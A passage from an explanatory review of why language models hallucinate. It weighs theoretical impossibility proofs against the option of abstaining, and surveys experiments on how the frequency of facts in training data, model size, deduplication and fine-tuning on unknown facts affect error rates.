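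### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, places the conflict inside the model. In this picture, different components each hold part of the model's knowledge and compete to influence the answer, like bidders in an auction. The components could be attention heads, for example, which are units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An ideal answer would have four properties:

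- **Truthful reporting:** each component reports what it actually holds.
- **Conservation of information:** the answer expresses no more confidence than the components supplied.
- **Participation:** every component with relevant knowledge contributes.
- **Optimality:** the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

The theorem applies only when a question makes the components contest a relevant fact that they all hold. In that case, no way of combining their reports has all four properties.

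Karpowicz illustrates the conflict with a question about the outcome of diplomatic negotiations between countries A and B in February 2025. The model knows that the two countries held talks and that A wanted a trade agreement, but it does not know the outcome. It could respond in four ways:

| Response | Karpowicz's objection |
|---|---|
| It has no information about the outcome | True, but leaves out what the model knows |
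| The countries agreed to cut tariffs by 15% | Complete and satisfying, but invented |
| They were negotiating a trade agreement, but the outcome is unknown | True and uses all the knowledge, but may disappoint the user |
| It is not certain about anything to do with the talks | Disclaims facts that the model does know |

The third response is hard to fault. It may be less satisfying than an invented tariff cut, but the model does not know the outcome, and optimality requires only the best answer that the available knowledge supports. The example shows that people might prefer the invented answer, so training on their preferences might reward it. This is again a problem with scoring, which developers can change. It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to the example, because nothing in it requires the model's components to compete over a fact that they all encode.

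Karpowicz proves the result in three settings. The first relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which concerns groups whose members have private information. For example, a group deciding whether to build a bridge can set charges that make honesty everyone's best policy and always lead to the best decision, but in general the charges will not balance. The theorem fits people who could gain by lying about how much they want the bridge, but it fits a neural network poorly, because training adjusts all the components together to reduce a single shared loss, and an attention head has no separate interest. Karpowicz describes this setting as idealised.

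In the second setting, the components make probability forecasts. Suppose two of them give the token that actually comes next probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the model averages these to 0.7. With natural logarithms, the components' losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40, while the loss of the combined forecast is 0.36. A gap like this appears whenever the forecasts for that token differ, and Karpowicz interprets it as confidence that the components did not supply. But the gap is also why averaging forecasts is useful, and in this example it appears even though the model favours the right token.

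The third setting comes closest to a real transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each component adds a score for every possible token, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Let LSE(z) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. With two components, the gap between the model's log-probability for a token and the sum of the components' own log-probabilities is

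LSE(z₁) + LSE(z₂) − LSE(z₁ + z₂)

which is always positive. Take a model that has only two possible tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, because both components score both tokens at zero. Each LSE is ln 2, so the gap is 0.69. Now describe the same model as three components, all with scores of zero, and the gap doubles to 1.39. The probabilities are still 1/2 and 1/2. A model that could not be less certain therefore has "excess confidence", and the amount depends on how the analyst divides it up.

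Karpowicz accepts this and describes the gap as a diagnostic that does not establish whether an answer is supported. The paper defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, so the theorem sets no minimum on how many falsehoods a model must state. The paper reports no empirical tests.

Karpowicz also discusses checking answers against outside evidence. Software can sometimes verify that an answer follows from a set of approved documents, but the documents may be wrong, or may not support an answer that is true. The paper cites *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), which proves that a detector cannot learn to recognise hallucinations from correct examples alone but can if experts supply labelled errors. The result on breadth also depended on negative examples.

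### The diagonal argument

Other proofs aim to show that every model must be wrong about something. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns one output for every input. They assume that each input has exactly one correct output, and say that a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. The proof adapts Georg Cantor's argument that some infinite sets are larger than others:

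1. List all possible inputs.
2. List all the models in some class, such as those that run in a reasonable amount of time, and include every stage of each model's training as a separate entry.
3. Make a table of what each entry outputs for each input.
4. Define the correct output for the first input as something other than what the first entry outputs, the correct output for the second input as something other than what the second entry outputs, and so on down the diagonal.

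The top corner of such a table might look like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct output | no | yes | no |

Every model is wrong at least once, on the input where its row meets the diagonal. If the correct output for the nth input is chosen to differ from the outputs of models 1 to n, every model makes infinitely many errors. Model 1 is then wrong on every input, model 2 on every input from the second onwards, and so on. Xu and colleagues also apply the argument to one model at a time. For any model and any way of training it, there is some set of correct answers that it will never fully learn. A model therefore cannot be guaranteed to eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own answers.

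The weakness is in step 4, which defines the "truth" as whatever the models do not output. If model 1 answers the first question with "Paris", then "Paris" is wrong by definition, even if the question was about the capital of France. The theorem shows that no model can learn every conceivable set of answers, but not that the facts people ask about form one of the sets a given model cannot learn. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, but that does not show this either.

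Some real problems cannot be solved by any program. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that any model that answers yes or no to every such question makes infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The researchers add that users ask chatbots questions of this kind, such as whether a loop in their code will end.

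The proof depends on the model having to answer every time. A program could run the user's code for a million steps, answer "yes" if the code stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would be right about infinitely many cases and never wrong. Xu and colleagues also list tasks that take too long for any current model, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than 10¹⁵ such strings. A chatbot can't print them all, but it can say so without stating anything false.

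In a brief discussion of abstention, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that once a model answers any question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world. This is true, but for the halting problem only one world matters, and in that world the program that waits a million steps makes no errors. They also note that their theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a database.

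### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They describe a single set of correct answers for which every possible language model makes infinitely many errors. No program can compute those answers, because such a program would itself be a model without errors. They also prove that the probability of an error can still be made as small as one likes.

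Both results can hold because users may hardly ever ask the questions in an infinite set. Suppose there is one question of each length, and users ask the shortest half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and the rest wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but it gives a wrong answer to fewer than one in a million of the questions users ask.

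The proof uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every question users are likely to ask. For the proof to hold, the questions in training and in use must come from the same distribution, and every training answer must be acceptable. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Suzuki and colleagues allow several acceptable answers to a question, so "I don't know" could be one of them.

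The required amount of data grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The 26 letters and the space form about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters, while language models train on around 10¹³ tokens. Suzuki and colleagues do not propose this as a practical method, and they show that without assumptions about language, no method can do much better in the worst case. Their argument succeeds as a reply to the diagonal argument, because it shows that infinitely many errors need not matter to users. It is little reason for confidence in current models, which are trained on far less data. It is also consistent with the statistical lower bound on errors, because the share of facts that appear only once would fall as the data came to cover nearly everything people ask.

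### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, reaches the same conclusion as the diagonal argument but rejects its reasoning. Xu objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so the number of possible questions is finite and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. Xu also objects that many questions have more than one good answer, and that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong one. The first objection is correct but matters little in practice, because there are far too many possible questions of even 20 characters to collect.

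Bowen Xu argues that in an open world nothing guarantees that old patterns will continue, however much data a model has learned from. In Bertrand Russell's example, a turkey is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but one day it is slaughtered instead. A related result in machine-learning theory, the "no free lunch" theorem, states that no learning method is better than the others unless one assumes something about the cases to come.

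This leads to a distinction between two kinds of hallucination. In the first, a model gets something in its training data wrong, which developers can in principle correct. In the second, the model extends a pattern to a new case where the pattern fails. Bowen Xu considers the second kind unavoidable. A separate program that detects errors would not solve the problem, because it would also encounter cases unlike those in its training data.

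A model that refused every question its training data do not answer directly would be no better than a database. Someone who has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. A model could do the same and still decline to guess a stranger's birthday.

The argument proves that no model can be guaranteed to be right about new cases. It leaves open whether a model must state its guesses confidently and how often those guesses will be wrong.

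### The reply that a model can abstain

OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since the answers to some questions cannot be determined, but a model that declines those questions has not hallucinated. Abstaining well may even be easier for a weaker model. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with limited ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

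Abstention is a good answer to the diagonal argument and the halting problem, where the errors come from having to answer. It is a less complete answer to the open-world argument, because a model cannot always detect its own uncertainty. A turkey that has been fed every morning would feel sure of being fed on the day it is killed, so it would not abstain. Abstention also leaves questions unanswered, and none of the proofs determines how many a model must leave. That depends on how well the model can separate what it knows from what it does not, which experiments would have to measure.

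The table compares what each argument assumes and what it implies for an assistant that people actually use.

| Argument | What it assumes | Does "I don't know" count as an error? | What follows for a real assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation in the limit (Kleinberg and Mullainathan) | An unknown language from a known list, with valid examples only | The game has no such option | It can avoid falsehoods by narrowing its range, with no guarantee of how soon |
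| Validity against breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Valid examples only, no invalid string possible, every valid string possible | Not a falsehood, but always abstaining would sacrifice breadth | Correct text alone may not be enough, and feedback on errors helps. No minimum error rate follows |
| Four properties (Karpowicz) | Components that compete or disagree, and a chosen way of adding up their contributions | Not a falsehood, but it may leave knowledge unused | Some ideals may conflict, but an honest partial answer is still possible |
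| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | One correct output per input, and any computable set of answers may be the truth | Yes, by the formal definition, although the paper accepts that a model that never answers never hallucinates | It cannot be right about everything, but no particular everyday question has to go wrong |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | A yes or no to every question about whether a program stops | The proof does not allow it | It should abstain when it cannot establish whether code will stop |
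| Negligible errors (Suzuki and colleagues) | Acceptable training answers, the same distribution in training and use, and vast amounts of data | Only if it is not an acceptable answer to that question | Infinitely many possible errors need not matter, but the data required are out of reach |
| Open world (Bowen Xu) | Future cases may differ from past ones in unforeseeable ways | No, but refusing everything new would make the model useless | It has no guarantee on new kinds of question, and may be wrong without any sign of doubt |

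## How repetition in pretraining data changes error rates

If the statistical view is right, a model's hallucination rate should rise with the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. Researchers have tested this on real training text and on artificial data in which they control how often each fact appears. Frequency affects the hallucination rate, but so do false statements in the text and the size of the model, and their effects are easy to confuse.

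### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each question in two sets of factual questions. A document counted as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

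People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. To test the effect of these documents more directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. This removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell a lot on the questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus, but only a little on those that had few, because the first model already did badly on them.

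The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain part of the drop. Removing every relevant document shows that a model needs some of them, but it doesn't show what happens when a fact appears twice instead of once, and the singleton theorem is about facts that appear that rarely.

### Changing the share of facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026, varied the singleton rate directly. They gave each true fact a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution, and then sampled the training data from the result. In a Pareto distribution most values are small and a few are very large. The chance that a fact has more than x copies is

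x^(−γ)

where γ is a number that the researchers choose. With γ at 1, one fact in ten has more than 10 copies. With γ at 3, only one in a thousand does, so far more of the facts in the sample appear just once.

The first models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

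Kalai and Vempala's bound would put a perfectly calibrated model's hallucination rate near 100% at the top of that range. The result is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns don't treat the experiment as a strict test of the formula. They found that the size of each effect varied considerably with the type of model and the data, so the direction of the relationship is better established than its slope.

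A bigram model also makes errors unrelated to missing facts, because it predicts each word from only the previous one. After "drama", it can give the year of any drama in its data, whatever the film's title. When a few heavily repeated films dominate the data, the model can produce fewer wrong combinations. Some of the rise in hallucination may therefore come from the greater variety of facts in the data rather than from singletons themselves.

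The researchers then fine-tuned four pretrained models, two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models learned faster, hallucinated less when generating biographies freely, and made fewer errors when prompted for a particular person's details. However, the researchers did not pretrain a model from scratch, and all four models are small and old by current standards.

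Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of singletons from that of variety in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a study of new materials. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. Every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 chemical systems, which are sets of elements such as iron and oxygen. The training sets differed only in how many systems appeared once. The more systems appeared once, the more often the model correctly predicted a material that was added to a materials database after the training data ended.

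That experiment counted correct predictions, not hallucinations. In another experiment, where variety could change, a higher singleton rate increased both correct predictions and hallucinations. Together, the results suggest that, as the theory requires, singletons lead a model to produce more statements that were not in its training data, whether true or false.

This has a cost for anyone who wants to remove rare facts from training data. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for a correct guess. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume instead that some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If the plausible statements that a model generates have an average chance g of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among them is

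g / (1 − g)

If one in five plausible new formulas is real, the model produces four false ones for each discovery. Training data with fewer singletons (facts that appear only once) would reduce both the false formulas and the discoveries. Fewer discoveries may be a large loss in chemistry, though fewer correct guesses would be no loss for birthdays.

### Repeating a small part of the data

Miao and Kearns deliberately increased miscalibration, the other term in the bound, by repeating some training examples. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving extra weight to all of them had no effect, because the model's probabilities depend only on relative counts.

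T5-small was trained normally for two thirds of the run, and then 5% of the examples were repeated ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while errors on prompted questions stayed at about their level before the change. Those errors would have kept falling slowly under ordinary training, so the claim that the method does not harm accuracy holds only relative to the point just before repetition began.

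The best time to repeat examples depended on the model's design. T5 has separate parts for reading input and generating output, while GPT-2, like most current chatbots, uses a single network that continues the text.

| Models | Repetition at the start | Repetition at the end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little effect on hallucination | Less hallucination | Little effect |
| GPT-2 medium and large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little effect |

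The paper's conclusion recommends repeating examples in the final stage, but doing so made results worse for the design closest to current models. The 40% figure comes from T5, and the benefit for GPT-2 was much smaller.

The hallucination rate here covers biographies that a model generates without being asked about anyone in particular. Repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated people, so it generates their biographies more often and other people's less often. The rate then falls even if the model has learned nothing more about anybody. Someone who asks about a person outside the repeated 5% gains little from this. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. They suggest repeating singletons instead of a random selection, which might teach the model something it had not already learned, but they did not test this.

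### When confident errors appear during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with six facts about each, and tracked what the models learned at each step. The wording changed every time, and the tests used wordings that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not answer just by reciting a memorised sentence.

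The model learned in three phases. First it learned which dates, towns and employers were common overall. Then its performance plateaued at the best level possible using only those overall frequencies, with no information about individuals. Finally it began to connect facts with names. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed to attend to the name when predicting a fact. To check this, the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

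The models also gave confident wrong predictions about people whose names never appeared in training. Ideally, they would have spread probability over all the possible facts according to how common each one is. This overconfidence appeared at the same time as knowledge about the people in the training data, though the models were still less confident about unfamiliar names than about names they had seen.

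These models put too much probability on particular wrong answers, whereas the singleton theorem describes errors that a model makes even when it spreads its probability evenly. The overconfidence probably arose because no new names appeared during training, so the loss did not penalize overconfident predictions about them. Unfamiliar names keep appearing in real text, so ordinary pretraining discourages such predictions at least somewhat. The experiment therefore shows that learning facts can produce confident errors, but it may overstate how strongly this happens in ordinary pretraining.

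In a second set of experiments, some people appeared more often than others. The probability of the kth most common person was proportional to

1 / k^a

so that everyone was equally common when a was 0, and the tenth person appeared a tenth as often as the first when a was 1. The plateau was shortest when a was between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeated exposure to a few people seems to help a model develop the general ability to recall facts about anyone. Beyond that range the models probably overfitted to the most common people.

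After the plateau, an uneven distribution became a disadvantage, because the model learned slowly about people it rarely saw. The best schedule began with a subset of the people and then switched to all of them equally. The singleton rate does not capture this benefit of repetition, since the order of examples does not change how many facts appear once. The schedule improved knowledge about people in the training data, which does not show that it would make a model less confident about people who are not in the data.

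### Concepts that do not exist

Rare facts are hard to test in large numbers because someone has to establish the right answers. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid this by asking about things that don't exist, so any answer that treats them as real is a hallucination. They combined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those absent from a corpus of 3.4 billion documents.

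The six models tested on the full set had an average hallucination rate of 16.2% when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists.

Jung and Gonen tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones by also asking models about real concepts with at most 15 matches in the corpus and common ones with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare concepts and 0.306 with those for common ones. The mix of ways the models abstained, such as admitting uncertainty or asking for context, was also much more similar between invented and rare concepts than between invented and common ones.

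This makes invented concepts a reasonable stand-in for rare ones when studying when models abstain. They are less useful for studying errors, because a model may know the right answer about a rare concept, in which case it should answer.

Frequency does not explain the large differences between models in these results. An invented concept should have a frequency of zero for every model, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7.3% of the questions about such concepts and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. Differences in post-training are a plausible cause, since all six models had been post-trained. Llama's rate was low partly because it tended to decline questions in general, including those about common concepts.

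### Academic references

The earlier argument about invented references assumed, without testing it, that most references appear many times in training text. Citation counts can be used to roughly test this. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described real papers with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

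Among the real papers, the model gave more accurate references for those with more citations. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. Accuracy began to rise steeply at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names, volumes and page numbers.

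Most of the errors were therefore in the details of papers that the model could name. This fits better with the suggestion that models store references badly than with the idea that the papers were missing from the training text. It is weaker evidence about the 17 invented papers, which have no citations to count. The sample is also small, and the model chose which papers to list.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used a much larger sample of 8,913 references from 38 models. The 24 topics ranged from fields with millions of scholarly works to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system scored each reference by how well its title, authors, year and other details matched a real publication. For 16 models with known sizes, the researchers fitted

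quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + c)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and c are constants estimated from the data. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Together, P and S explained 60% of the variation across four model families, and 74% to 94% within individual families.

In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22 for Llama models. A tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across the model families. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure does not isolate the effect of repetition, because a larger field has more papers to remember as well as more mentions of each.

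### Model size and recall

The singleton bound does not depend on model size. A larger model cannot supply a fact missing from its data, but it can store and recall more of what the data contain. Kandpal and colleagues found that on trivia questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which had 560 million parameters. They extrapolated the trend for rarer facts and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the relevant text.

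More recent results make that forecast look pessimistic, although they come from a different test. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could usually supply it when given the passage that came just before it in the article. To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where a certain band played its first gig.

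GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. The gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 points for recall. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

For these facts, frequency seems to determine how easily a model can recall something it has already learned. This problem differs from the missing birthday in the singleton theorem, and abstention is not its only remedy. But developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in pretraining, so even a fact from a rarely visited page may be much better covered than one in the minutes of a town meeting. The high storage rate may therefore not extend to true singletons.

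Size can also make a model more likely to answer. The table gives hallucination rates from Jung and Gonen for two kinds of question about concepts that don't exist.

| Model | What an invented term means | Where an invented event, work or place is located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 22.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 8.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 13.7% | 43.1% |
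| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 50.9% | 36.2% |

In both families, the largest model hallucinated more than the next largest one tested. Post-training may also have differed, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. Still, they show that a model can be better at recalling real facts but worse at declining questions about invented ones.

### When frequency causes the error

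Frequent statements can also keep a model from using rarer facts it has learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer Einstein because text about special relativity mentions him so often.

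The researchers wrote 2,925 questions that each describe two similar scientists and then add a fact that rules one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The researchers did not count how often facts appear in the training data, so the role of frequency is an inference from the models' answers. If that inference is right, repeating a fact more often could improve answers about that fact while causing errors on questions where it is the tempting wrong answer.

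### False text, deduplication and copying

False statements in the training text are a separate cause of error. Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise the hallucination rate, since their proofs assume error-free text. Repetition should make the effect worse, because the pretraining loss doesn't distinguish repeated falsehoods from repeated truths. *HALoGEN* traced some false outputs to false training text, which supports this, but none of the frequency experiments varied the share of false statements, so they can't show how much cleaning a pretraining corpus would help. In related evidence from post-training, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorised false facts they had generated during reinforcement learning, even when they later retracted them.

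Cleaning the pretraining data would not remove the errors that come from missing facts, and a filter that discards obscure pages could do harm by removing true facts along with false ones. Deleting every fact that appears only once would bring the measured singleton rate to zero, but people would still ask about those facts, and the model would have lost its only source for them.

Developers deduplicate training data, removing repeated copies of a document, to prevent overfitting and to make models less likely to reproduce private text. Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the practice of deduplicating everything, but they added copies to small artificial datasets and did not compare models trained on a web corpus with and without duplicates.

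The effect of repetition depends on whether it comes from copying or from independent sources. Deduplication may reduce a press release carried by 50 websites to one copy, but it should keep all 50 reports of an event that 50 journalists wrote up separately. The Good-Turing estimate behind the singleton theorem assumes independent samples, so copying every document once would bring the singleton count to zero without adding any of the missing facts. The copies might help the model remember what the documents state, but they would not lower the minimum error rate for a calibrated model.

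Repeating a whole dataset can also have mixed effects. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained a model on the same materials data three or five times instead of once in the second stage of fine-tuning, the number of new materials it correctly predicted rose if the data had few singletons and fell if they had many. Calibration also worsened most where singletons were common. Because these predictions were about new materials, the result does not show whether extra passes would reduce hallucination about known facts.

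Synthetic repetition could instead restate a fact in different words. This is closer to what Zucchet and colleagues did, since their models saw many differently worded biographies of each person and learned facts that they could use in new sentences. The approach is reasonable for facts that a developer has already checked. If a language model writes the new versions and nobody checks them, any error it introduces enters the training text, and further rewording would repeat it.

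## How fine-tuning data teaches a model to guess or to decline

A model can also learn to guess during fine-tuning even when every example answer is correct, as OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarised. In one of his examples, the question is what genre Star Wars belongs to and the answer is "Sci-Fi". A base model has almost certainly learned this already, so the example only teaches it how to use a fact it has. In another example, the question is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called and the answer is "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model has no basis for that answer, so the example trains it to respond to such questions with a plausible title.

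The people who write fine-tuning examples can't easily match them to what the model knows, because they don't know which facts it has learned. Having a stronger model write the examples doesn't help either. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, since it would learn to answer like ChatGPT without having the same facts. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the small model might copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions the small model could have answered.

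According to Goldberg, a model that trains on an answer it doesn't know may just memorise that answer, which is harmless but not very useful. The danger is that it instead generalises and learns to answer without knowing. Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that a model can simply learn that the film is called "Solo", as it would in pretraining, if fine-tuning updates all of its parameters. The other was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before.

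*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on facts could do more harm than good beyond a certain point. Better-controlled tests followed in 2024.

### Adding unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first sorted questions by how well a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer them. The questions asked for simple facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. The researchers asked the model each question using ten different prompts, each containing four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

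| Category | How the base model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer at all | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets whose share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%, and tested it on other facts. They treated lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

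The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy typically peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did so little harm that deleting them made hardly any difference. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every example, the unknown ones did much more harm. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% accuracy with early stopping to 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

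These results answer the first objection to Schulman's argument. The model did learn the new facts, and it still became worse at recalling others.

### A fine-tuning set with half its facts unknown

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their results:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples, and the base model lacks the facts in 5,000 of them. If training stops when the model has learned all the known examples and 500 of the unknown ones, K is 0.5 and U is 0.05, and the formula gives an accuracy of 40.1%. If training continues until the model has learned every example, U rises to 0.5 and the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

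In the actual experiment with a half-unknown set, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The formula predicts this loss fairly well but puts both accuracies too low. Accuracy also fell on kinds of fact absent from the fine-tuning data, although the coefficient of U was only −3.0.

The developer could instead keep the 5,000 unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this too. The table gives percentages of all test questions, calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for how many questions the model answered.

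| Label on unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels removed about one right answer for every five wrong answers they prevented, so they would raise the score on any test that deducts more than about 0.2 points per wrong answer. They also made long training much less harmful, since 61.8% of the answers the model gave were right whether training stopped early or ran long.

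### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why relabelling works. When a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. Suppose half the unfamiliar examples in a multiple-choice training set have the answer B and half have the answer C. With natural logarithms, a model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has an average loss of 1.39 on these examples. A model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 0.69, even if it knows nothing about the questions. Kang and colleagues called this a "blind guess" and predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a question was unfamiliar.

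They trained Llama 2 7B on a set like this, in which the answers to the familiar examples were spread evenly over the four letters. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved closer to half B and half C. A second model, trained on unfamiliar examples with evenly spread answers, moved towards an even spread over the four letters as the questions became less familiar.

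The researchers also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, and it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen examples, and it abstained about equally often however familiar the question was. It therefore matters which examples are labeled "I don't know", as well as how many.

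Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored as badly as a wrong answer, and abstained when abstaining scored better.

Reward models can also guess when they score unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. A reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether or not they were true, if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct, and low scores if all of them were false. Scores that are too high do more harm, because they reward a language model for making things up. Language models trained with reward models designed to avoid such scores wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

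### Facts the model has barely learned

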